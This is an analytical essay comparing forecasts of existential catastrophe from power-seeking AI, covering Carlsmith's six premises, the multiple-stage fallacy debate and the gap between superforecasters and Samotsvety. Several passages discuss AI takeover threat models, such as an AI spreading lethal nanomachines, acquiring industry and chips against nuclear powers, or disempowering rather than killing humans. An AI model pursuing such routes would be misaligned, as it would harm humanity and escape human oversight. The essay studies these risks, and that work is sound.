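|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| All three | 1% | 35% | 18% |

The average probabilities for the three premises are Carlsmith's own figures, and multiplying them gives 10.4%. The correct answer for this forecaster is about 18%, because nearly all the cases in which all three premises hold are ones without warnings. If each premise is judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the three probabilities are 40%, 74% and 60%. Using them would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 8.8%.

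Carlsmith meant his figures to be conditional, so he may already have allowed for some of this. In his replies to Nate Soares of MIRI, he said he had been thinking about revising Disempowerment to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar failures and complete loss of control. Soares had written in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he expected few warning shots, because an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone, and development might cross that gap very quickly. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and bet that governments still would not ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

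Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but also thought the public reaction to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island was instructive. If a rogue system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change policy but doubted it would happen, because the system would have to be strong enough to kill that many people yet weak enough to be stopped.

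Avoiding extreme probabilities lowers the total even when a forecaster has no particular views about correlation. Soares observed that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will drift towards a total of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. The imagined dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* gives a more extreme example, in which a claim with a correct probability of 90% is split into 24 sub-claims. A forecaster who gives each sub-claim a seemingly confident 95% ends up with a total of 29%. Reaching 90% would take about 99.6% on each.

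Soares also tested himself. His quick answers to Carlsmith's three-premise version multiplied to 77% and his answers to the six-premise version to 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. Some of the drop is legitimate, because the shorter version covers more scenarios. Carlsmith's own estimates came to about 5% on both versions, whereas someone who defaulted to 50% on every premise would have got a total eight times higher from the shorter one. This is some evidence against Soares's suspicion, though Carlsmith thought it a weak check.

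Soares recommends making later probabilities more extreme as earlier steps come true. If the first few surprises on a list happen, whoever wrote the list probably understood something others had missed. Carlsmith agreed and suggested facts that might play this role, including a rapid takeoff in AI abilities, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". But he didn't think the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought those premises were linked mainly because learning whether each is true would give us evidence about whose picture of the world is right.

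A forecaster leaves out other routes by treating a step as required when the outcome could happen without it. Trump never needed to survive Silver's endgame, because he collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. Carlsmith had already called his total a lower bound for this reason. Soares suggested further routes, such as someone accidentally releasing a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith replied that almost any story of AI catastrophe involves most of his premises, and that scenarios outside them did not seem to him to make up anywhere near half of the risk. If they did, his 5% would become 10%. Missing routes could therefore matter a good deal to a funder, but if Carlsmith is right about how common they are, they explain very little of the gap between his 5% and Soares's 77%.

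### Steps to doom and steps to survival

Soares mainly objected to the outcome Carlsmith had chosen to split into steps. Carlsmith knew that some people think it virtuous to be sceptical of any claim, so he had also restated his argument positively, in terms of things going well. Soares pointed out that in this version humanity survives if any one of several things goes well. Someone who gives each of six such things a 50% chance will conclude that survival is 63/64 likely, the same result as in the original version.

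He wanted a list of things that must all go right. For illustration, he supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is pretty easy, and the research community takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%.

The same three beliefs can be written as steps toward catastrophe, though Soares did not write them that way. There is a 50% chance that there is too little time, a 25% chance that the problem is hard, and a 40% chance that the research community is inadequate. If catastrophe requires all three, its probability is 50% × 25% × 40%, or 5%. If the three are independent, the possible futures divide as follows.

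| Futures | Share | Outcome if survival needs every step | Outcome if doom needs every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three go right | 22.5% | Survival | Survival |
| Some go right and some wrong | 72.5% | Doom | Survival |
| All three go wrong | 5% | Doom | Doom |
| Total probability of doom | | 77.5% | 5% |

These totals almost match the estimates of Soares and Carlsmith, by coincidence. The totals differ only in the outcome they assume for the mixed futures, which neither list of steps covers. A forecaster who thinks that 40% of the mixed futures end badly should give doom 5% + 29%, or 34%, and survival 22.5% + 43.5%, or 66%.

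A forecaster who conditions correctly and includes every route will get the same total however they divide up the event. One reader of the dialogue jokingly coined the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that multiplying conditional probabilities is itself invalid. But the probabilities people give when asked can be inconsistent. Someone who answers 60% to each of three steps to doom, and 60% to each of three steps to survival, has given each outcome a probability of 21.6% and left 57% unaccounted for. Asking them both sets of questions would expose the inconsistency, but a questionnaire about doom alone cannot. Good Judgment did at least add a question about the fallacy when it gave the reviewers' questionnaire to superforecasters.

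Carlsmith thought that Soares's survival argument depended on whether humanity really needs all three things. He thought there was surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years' notice, or of a not very competent research community solving an easy version of the problem. He also argued that claims have a degree of "true conjunctiveness". The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you really does need several unlikely things to happen, so breaking it into steps is the right way to judge it. Where an underlying fact links the steps, he thought that fact should be a premise itself. In Trump's case, that might have been whether he was a really effective campaigner.

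Soares accepted that some outcomes require many things to happen while others can come about in many ways, but he thought survival belonged to the first group. This disagreement is more about the world than about method, and it depends on how many mistakes humanity can survive. If one badly designed system is enough to end everything, survival requires a long run of successes. But people may usually be able to notice a failure and recover, in which case catastrophe would require a long run of failures.

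Pessimists can commit the fallacy too. In the dialogue, the pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when humans can correct an AI's mistakes and the time when they can't, and that people will not get them all right on the first attempt. The optimist replies that this treats linked problems as separate. By the same reasoning, an image generator would have to learn hands, birds, composition and colour one after another, each with its own chance of failure, and nobody could have built one.

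Eli Lifland, another reviewer and a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, thought Carlsmith should have started from the situation humanity needs to reach, much as good players of a strategy board game aim for positions from which they expect to win. For AI, that means a situation in which there is almost no chance that anyone will ever create a power-seeking system that causes a catastrophe. Intermediate steps might include an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safer AI systems policing the other developers. Carlsmith instead asked how humanity might end up in catastrophe, and Lifland believed this encouraged readers to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and to forget how many developers there could be.

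Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 65%, so a reader who pictures only one developer will underestimate the risk. If they all use the same methods and would make the same mistakes, the risk is much closer to 10%. Lifland's point is therefore strongest where developers differ, or where new ones keep appearing for decades.

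Carlsmith replied that forecasting the whole route to a good future would bring in subjects he had deliberately left out, such as people misusing well-behaved AI or a merely mediocre future. He agreed that he could have put more emphasis on reaching a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity. Lifland answered that one can ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. That narrower question seems a fair addition to the six premises, and it would not require the wider forecast Carlsmith wanted to avoid.

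### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a good test of the objection because it took multiplication further than any other entry to Open Philanthropy's contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted the contest's definition of AGI as requiring systems to be already doing nearly all valuable work at scale by 2043, and they multiplied ten conditional probabilities.

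| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
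| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Both men were enthusiastic about AI, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They wrote that the result had surprised them, and conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they denied that they had ignored alternative paths or failed to condition. They said they had described the steps generically, without assuming a particular kind of algorithm, and that conditioning had lowered some of their estimates and raised others. In a world close to AGI they expected far faster construction of chip factories and power plants, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war, because a rival country might attack if it saw that its economy and military power were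 about to become worthless. The war estimate is a reasonable exception to the pattern in the Trump example, where conditioning on earlier success makes later success more likely.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handle the last five steps less convincingly. If chips and power have already expanded massively by 2043, no war or depression can have stopped that expansion. The five chances of derailment, which together cut the total to 38% of what it would otherwise be, should then be much smaller. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that it might make more sense to estimate chip production on the assumption that nothing derails it, and said they had kept the favourable and unfavourable factors in separate groups. The multiplication is correct if they made that assumption in their 46% estimate, but otherwise they have counted some of the same dangers twice. Even removing all five derailments raises the total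 only to 1.1%, well below the 10% given by the most sceptical judge on Open Philanthropy's panel.

Their defence did not deal with the reluctance to give high probabilities. They argued that reaching 10% would require answers that feel unreasonably high, but Yudkowsky's complaint is that correct answers to a long series of conditional questions often feel that way. Ten steps need to average about 79% to reach 10%. The essay's ten steps average 58% (the geometric mean), and Carlsmith's six premises average 61%. The two forecasts are of different events, but their averages are similar, and ten steps at Carlsmith's average would give only 0.7%. Much of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and the essay's 0.4% therefore comes from the number of steps.

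The 16% for running costs is harder to dismiss as a habit of caution, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated it. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and thought it 80% likely that an AGI's needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of this. They judged current hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected its cost-efficiency to improve by at most about 100 times in 15 years. A critic of this step has to dispute one of those estimates. Removing the step would raise the total to 2.5%.

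The routes the essay leaves out matter most if readers use it to judge the danger from AI. The contest's organisers had said that their real interest was the existential threat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised that a system designing a deadly virus would need to do so only once, whatever it cost to run, but they set such cases aside because they took the contest to be about AI doing useful work in bulk. Some of the most feared scenarios don't require the steps about price, robots and mass production, and the other seven steps multiply to 9%. So the essay is weak evidence against Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines, since an APS system could be expensive to run and have no robots.

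### What people miss when they don't list the steps

Asking for a single overall probability also introduces bias, because people find detailed stories more believable than they should. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment on professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations within the year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario was only one way relations could break down.

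Stories of AI takeover are open to the same mistake. Soares described an AI that builds microscopic machines, spreads them until they are in every person's blood, and then kills everyone at once. Carlsmith answered that takeover stories get harder to tell without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or almost unlimited hacking. Soares considered those abilities, along with directly manipulating human minds, easily enough for a takeover. A forecaster considering Disempowerment has to ask how much depends on these abilities, and someone who goes straight from the story to a total can overlook that question.

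Kaufman defended listing steps for a similar reason. Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the chances of cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He also said he wasn't looking for reasons to say no, since he had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up. He admitted that an early version had so many catch-all categories that they gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons", which he had corrected. He also thought that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and what will go wrong.

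His best evidence comes from business. Companies routinely estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the proportions expected to complete each step, and Kaufman wrote that this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. But a company can compare its estimates with last month's sales and learn which steps it tends to misjudge. Forecasters working through Carlsmith's premises have no earlier AI takeovers, or near misses on that scale, to check their estimates against.

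## The case for the superforecasters' low numbers, and a forecasting team that disagreed

Superforecasters also give low numbers when they aren't asked to multiply the probabilities of separate premises. XPT participants were asked for a single probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, against 3% for the tournament's AI experts. A few participants may have multiplied anyway, since one recalled that about an eighth of his group had borrowed Carlsmith's structure and put in their own numbers. But the multi-stage fallacy is unlikely to explain most of the answers.

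FRI sorted participants into teams and asked each team to write up the main arguments its members had made for their forecasts. Rose Hadshar and FRI later published long extracts from these write-ups. Most of the arguments for low estimates relate to one of Carlsmith's premises.

### Reasons to expect humans to survive and stay in control

One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the rest of the world, number about ten thousand. An AI that wanted resources, or feared that humans would switch it off, would have little reason to hunt these people down. Few events in history come close to this scale. In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that Genghis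 Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. He was unsure whether anything in recorded history would meet even the tournament's lower threshold, the death of 10% of humanity within five years.

These are good reasons for a low probability of extinction, but they hardly affect Carlsmith's total probability, which covers any permanent loss of human control. One team argued that an AGI would no more exterminate remote tribes than the world's raccoons, since neither threatens it. But raccoons have no say in what humans do with the planet, so the comparison fits Carlsmith's idea of disempowerment fairly well. Another team thought that AI systems involved in human affairs would probably want "to control and not destroy", because people could be useful to them. That argument makes extinction less likely, but it concedes Carlsmith's Disempowerment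 premise.

Other arguments do lower the probability of Disempowerment. One team reasoned that a hostile AGI would have to gain control of chip supplies, mining and robot manufacturing while humans tried to stop it. The United States has forces all over the world and under the sea, and Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan have serious capabilities of their own. The AGI could fail at many points if it had to build an industrial base in view of several nuclear powers. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that an AGI might develop technologies nobody has thought of, and then it would not need the long, visible preparation that the argument relies on.

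Some optimists expected AI systems to be restricted to particular functions, or expected other AGIs to act as checks on a rogue one. Restricted systems would lower the probability of Incentives, because Carlsmith's main doubt about that premise was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work. Rival AGIs would lower the probability of Disempowerment but might raise that of High-Impact Failures, since more developers have more chances to make a mistake. A forecaster who expects many competing systems can therefore consistently give a trillion-dollar accident a higher probability than Carlsmith did and a takeover a much lower one. One team raised the possibility that AGIs competing for control of the future would wipe out humanity as a by-product.

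Slow adoption mainly lowers the probability of High-Impact Failures. Several forecasters expected people to keep a human in the loop wherever AI could do great harm. One team saw no reason ever to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because the delays inherent in nuclear war make faster decisions worthless and a misread sensor could be disastrous. Others answered that militaries already want to respond faster to a suspected attack, and that people will hand over vital systems because doing so is efficient. The case for keeping humans in control is also stronger for nuclear weapons than for finance or electricity grids, where faster decisions are useful and failures could cause a trillion dollars of damage.

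Forecasters who gave low probabilities also expected people to notice problems and correct them. One team thought that forecasters without a base rate tend to underestimate defence, and that the attention now going to AI safety might produce breakthroughs. Breakthroughs would lower the probability of Alignment Difficulty, and the regulation that others expected would lower that of High-Impact Failures. A team member who disagreed cited a forecasting tournament on Hypermind, where participants had predicted too little progress on most AI benchmarks but too much on the only one somewhat related to safety. He called this an isolated data point, but the optimists gave no measurement to support their claim about defence.

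Finally, some forecasters doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. They thought it would need new scientific breakthroughs, and they cited earlier failed predictions, such as those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But scepticism about Timelines explains only part of the low numbers. Good Judgment's panel gave APS systems by 2070 a higher probability than Carlsmith did, yet its total probability was lower. After the XPT, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070 and then give the probability of extinction.

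| Median probability of extinction | 78 superforecasters | AI experts (21 to 23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates falls from about nine to about six if AGI is assumed, and much further with the later deadline. The experts put nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the superforecasters put two-thirds of it in the following century. A belief in slow adoption and repeated chances to correct mistakes would produce this pattern. The samples are small, and the later questions did not define extinction or restrict its cause, so the ratios are rough.

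### What a good record can and cannot show

A reader who finds these reasons unconvincing might still trust the people who gave them. Superforecasters got their name in the 2011 to 2015 competition that AI Impacts describes. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower averages are better. To get a low average, a forecaster must be calibrated, so that events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time, and must also be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

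Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, repeats the claim that superforecasters beat CIA analysts with access to classified information by roughly 30% on geopolitical questions. Much of the data behind that comparison is still secret, and some analysts may have been forecasting outside their own specialities. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than people often assume that good forecasters beat experts on the experts' own subject.

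Superforecasters are also further from a field that attracts people who already worry about AI. A commenter on Hadshar's post noted that 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members treat AI risk as a priority. The commenter also suspected anchoring, because four of the seven earlier estimates in the background material on AI risk were 5%. A participant who had put extinction from AI at 22% thought the anchors had instead discouraged people from going above the figures of Ord and Carlsmith. Selection into the field is the more persuasive explanation, but it doesn't show that the experts are wrong, since people who correctly saw a danger would also be more likely to work on it.

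The superforecasters' record, besides being short-range, is weak evidence of their accuracy on very small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 3%, forecasting 0.38% instead worsens the average Brier score by less than 0.001. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 70% worsens it by 0.01, about fifteen times as much. A forecaster could therefore understate small risks by a factor of eight and still have an excellent record. Detecting the error would require many such forecasts. If 100 independent events each have a 3% chance, at least one will happen 95% of the time, compared with 32% of the time if each has a 0.38% chance.

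People's answers about tiny risks also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The commenter who raised anchoring noted that the general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when FRI changed the format and the examples. Superforecasters' answers presumably vary less, but nobody has shown that their skill with ordinary probabilities carries over to tiny ones.

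Geopolitics offers many past wars, elections and sanctions from which to estimate a base rate, but AI has no comparable history. Another commenter on Hadshar's post thought this lack of history made expertise more valuable in AI than in world politics, which everyone grows up reading about. The commenter who had raised anchoring answered that extinction by a rogue AI would involve some kind of struggle, and that software experts know little about weapons or war. Any base rate for AI depends on which past events the forecaster chooses. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gives starting estimates, from 5% to 60%, of AGI's control over the resources humans now hold. It found that the expected degree of control far exceeded the odds of extinction. Base rates therefore support the superforecasters on extinction more than on Disempowerment.

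In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) described how far he defers to the superforecasters. Good Judgment's panel had put his scenario at 1%, and he lowered his own estimate only somewhat. The written reviews had not moved him much, and he was unsure how much weight the raw numbers deserved on long-range questions. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less so. He had also thought lower numbers more likely, which limits how far they should move him. For example, if he started at 10%, thought there was a 20% chance that the panel's estimate would be higher than his, and would have gone up to 14% in that case, he should go down to 9% when it is lower (20% × 14% + 80% × 9% = 10%).

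He also suggested that the superforecasters' numbers could be right even if their essays were unimpressive. Much of the disagreement concerns how much weight to give to considerations that everyone already knows, and good forecasters may have their greatest advantage there.

### Why the experts did not persuade them

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and was more worried about AI than most of the others, blamed the format. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he thought discussion had mostly finished after a couple of weeks. The organisers set 59 questions and asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

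McCluskey also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. The man probably had similar doubts that he never described. McCluskey guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. He was unimpressed by the experts too, and wrote that most of the changes of mind might have been "the blind leading the blind."

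Other participants complained of low effort. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. Another remembered a forecaster who put the number of humans yet to be born below 100. A participant who stayed to the end disagreed and said that most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

Poor engagement might explain why the XPT's superforecasters did not change their forecasts, but it is a weaker explanation of Good Judgment's low estimates. Each of Good Judgment's 21 reviewers completed a long questionnaire about Carlsmith's report, and the panel later debated the questions on a shared platform.

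### Samotsvety's higher forecasts

The argument from track record is weaker because Samotsvety, a forecasting team that also has a strong record, disagreed with the superforecasters. Two of its members, Lifland and Sempere, started the team with Misha Yagudin to compete on the forecasting site INFER, and later invited others with very strong records, most of them from Good Judgment Open. A few members were superforecasters, and about five had some expertise in AI. Some had joined through social connections, which Lifland said tilted the team towards effective altruism.

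The team had discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Most members had read it, though the busiest had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. Lifland had expected a great deal of scepticism, but he reported afterwards that almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070. A reader asked for the team's other numbers, and the FTX Foundation separately requested forecasts on three questions, so Lifland sent the members a survey. Eleven people answered, and Samotsvety (2022) published the results that September, without the forecasters' reasons for lack of time.

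| Question | All 11 | The 5 without close earlier ties to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The first two questions assume that no other catastrophe comes before the AI in question. To combine the answers, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If five people said 3%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 91.5%, dropping the two extremes would leave odds of 1/9, 1/3 and 2/3. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.29, which corresponds to a probability of about 23%. The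 ordinary average is 25% for those three answers and 34% for all five. The method limits the influence of any one person, which matters in a team whose members ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

The range is so wide that it is hard to speak of the team's view. Lifland thought a wide range was normal for such difficult questions and said a narrow one would have made him worry about herding. He also said that in a few cases there were one or two outliers at each end while the other answers were fairly close together. His own estimate for takeover by 2100 was 35%, and he could imagine ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% after further thought. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his figures for the six premises multiply to 30%. He and Carlsmith both give 65% for Timelines, so their results differ only because of the later premises.

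### Three answers to nearly the same question

Beckstead, Samotsvety and Good Judgment's panel all estimated the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070.

| Forecaster | Answer | What counts | Deadline for the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckstead, September 2022 | 15% | Extinction or drastic loss of potential through loss of control of AGI | None |
| Samotsvety, September 2022 | 38% | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None |
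| Good Judgment's panel, May 2023 | 6% | The same as for Beckstead | 2200 |

Samotsvety's figure is more than six times the panel's, and Beckstead's is two and a half times as high. Differences in wording explain little of these gaps. Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future, reported that roughly four-fifths of the AI risk Samotsvety estimated came from takeover, so its figure for something closer to loss of control would be about 30% rather than 38%. The 2200 deadline also lowers the panel's answer, but it could explain the whole gap with Beckstead only if the panel expected 9 of his 15 percentage points of risk to fall more than 130 years after AGI.

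Lifland attributed the disagreement to skill. He ranked Samotsvety's combined forecasts above those of superforecasters and below only the estimates of people with great judgement who had spent a very long time on the question, such as Carlsmith, though he admitted that he was biased. When commenters on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, the version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, pressed him for evidence, he cited results on INFER and two bad superforecaster predictions, one of them about Covid cases. One commenter agreed that the Covid question had been easy but replied that anyone who looks for mistakes by an elite group can find a few. A superforecaster in the same discussion conceded that his colleagues sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because nothing rewards them for studying every question in depth.

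Lifland used a similar argument about effort to dismiss Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users put the risk at 2% to 2.5%. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the site's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. That may be a fair reason to dismiss Metaculus, but it doesn't distinguish Samotsvety from Good Judgment's reviewers, who had studied the same report and sent in their first forecasts in the same month as his survey. The two groups also have similar kinds of records, since Samotsvety recruited mostly from the public site run by Good Judgment. Someone who defers to forecasters with good records therefore still has to choose between 6% and 38%.

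Community ties explain some of the gap. The five members without close earlier ties to effective altruism were as confident as the rest that advanced AI would arrive this century, but gave only 23% for catastrophe after AGI. Ignoring the trimming, the other six must have averaged about 50% for the team to reach 38%. But 23% is still almost four times the panel's figure, and it comes from only three answers, since the highest and lowest of the five were dropped. The five had also discussed the report with their colleagues for weeks, and several had become more involved in the movement since joining, so their answers were not independent of the rest of the team's.

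The effect of selection is harder to measure. The founders chose new members partly for their sensible comments, and people tend to find comments they agree with sensible. Lifland was surprised by the team's answers, which is some evidence that he had not picked people for their views on AI, but discussion with him and the other founders may still have changed those views.

Lifland said he would be excited to see a tournament between Samotsvety, superforecasters and any other willing team. Such a contest could test his claim about skill if it included many AI questions that close within a few years. A clear win for Samotsvety on those questions would support its higher estimates only modestly, because accuracy about next year's AI systems may not extend to takeover. To test the effect of social ties and discussion, an organiser could collect each person's probability in private before they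 joined a team, randomly assign people with equally good records to different teams, and ask again after the teams had argued about the report. If forecasters drifted towards the view of whichever team they had joined, the gap between 38% and 6% would be better explained by forecasters' teammates than by their judgement.

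## Where along the six premises the groups part

Samotsvety's members gave only overall probabilities, so their survey cannot show which premises they and other forecasters disagree on. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, so a reader can compare each one with Carlsmith's own.

The Future Fund started Good Judgment's project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding, under the $231,000 contract, when FTX collapsed. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters independently filled in the reviewers' questionnaire. Ten of them described themselves as experts on AI. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and 12 more superforecasters joined. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast,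 including older answers from those who made no change in May.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
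| Product | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Between the two rounds, the superforecasters' median moved further from Carlsmith's figure on every premise. Their medians started slightly above his figures on the first three and rose, and started below his on the last three and fell. The product of their medians fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, although their direct estimate of the overall probability rose from 0.3% to 1%. Discussion may not be the only cause. The group also had 12 new members, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the rounds probably helped raise the median for Timelines.

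### Dividing up the gap

The panel and Carlsmith give similar probabilities that power-seeking AI does at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. Multiplying the first four premises gives 10.4% for the panel and 13.5% for Carlsmith. The panel's product for the first three premises is higher, at 42% against his 21%, but it thinks a trillion-dollar failure much less likely than he does. The estimates differ widely after all six premises, with Carlsmith at 5.1% and the panel at 0.2%, a ratio of about 25.

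The ratios on the six premises multiply, so it is natural to divide the gap among them on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment is eight times the panel's 5%, which is three doublings. The whole gap is a factor of 25, about 4.6 doublings, so Disempowerment accounts for 3 out of 4.6, or 65%. A premise on which the panel gave the higher figure has a negative share, because it offsets part of the gap.

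| Premise | Carlsmith's product so far | Panel's product so far | Carlsmith's figure divided by the panel's | Doublings | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.3 | −6% |
| Incentives | 52% | 72% | 0.89 | −0.2 | −4% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 20.8% | 41.8% | 0.69 | −0.5 | −12% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 10.4% | 2.6 | 1.4 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 5.4% | 0.5% | 8 | 3.0 | 65% |
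| Catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 27% |

The last three premises account for 122% of the gap, and the first three offset the extra 22%. With the solo medians from September 2022, the gap is smaller, a ratio of 5.8, but Disempowerment still accounts for 62% of it. High-Impact Failures accounts for 44% and Catastrophe for only 12%.

The shares depend on where Carlsmith drew the lines between premises. If he had set the threshold for High-Impact Failures at $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the panel would presumably have given that premise a much lower probability and Disempowerment a higher one. Some of the 65% would then have moved up one row in the table without anyone changing their mind.

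### The split among the superforecasters

The ten self-described AI experts and the other eleven forecasters differed greatly in their solo answers. One of the eleven left Alignment Difficulty blank and answered the last two premises in words such as "less than 0.5%", which count as the lowest answer in the medians below.

| Premise | 10 AI experts | Product so far | 11 others | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
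| Timelines | 75% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 67% | 82% | 49% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 44% | 40% | 20% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 5.9% | 40% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 0.8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 0.2% | 95% | 0.7% |

Both subgroups put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at 0.8%, but they disagree about the premises that lead to it. The AI experts were more inclined than the others or Carlsmith to think that safe systems will be much harder to build. They then gave a trillion-dollar failure a third of the probability that the others did. One of them put Alignment Difficulty at 100% and High-Impact Failures at 0.001%. These answers are consistent if you expect people to recognise that the systems are unsafe and keep them away from anything important. A forecaster who expects that does not disagree with Carlsmith about machine learning,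 and evidence that alignment is hard would not change their forecast.

The groups are small and their answers vary widely. The AI experts' 13.5% for High-Impact Failures is the midpoint between answers of 7% and 20%, and their answers ranged from 0.001% to 80%. Still, the difference goes against the idea that superforecasters give low numbers because they know too little about AI, since those who claimed to know the subject were more sceptical about serious accidents.

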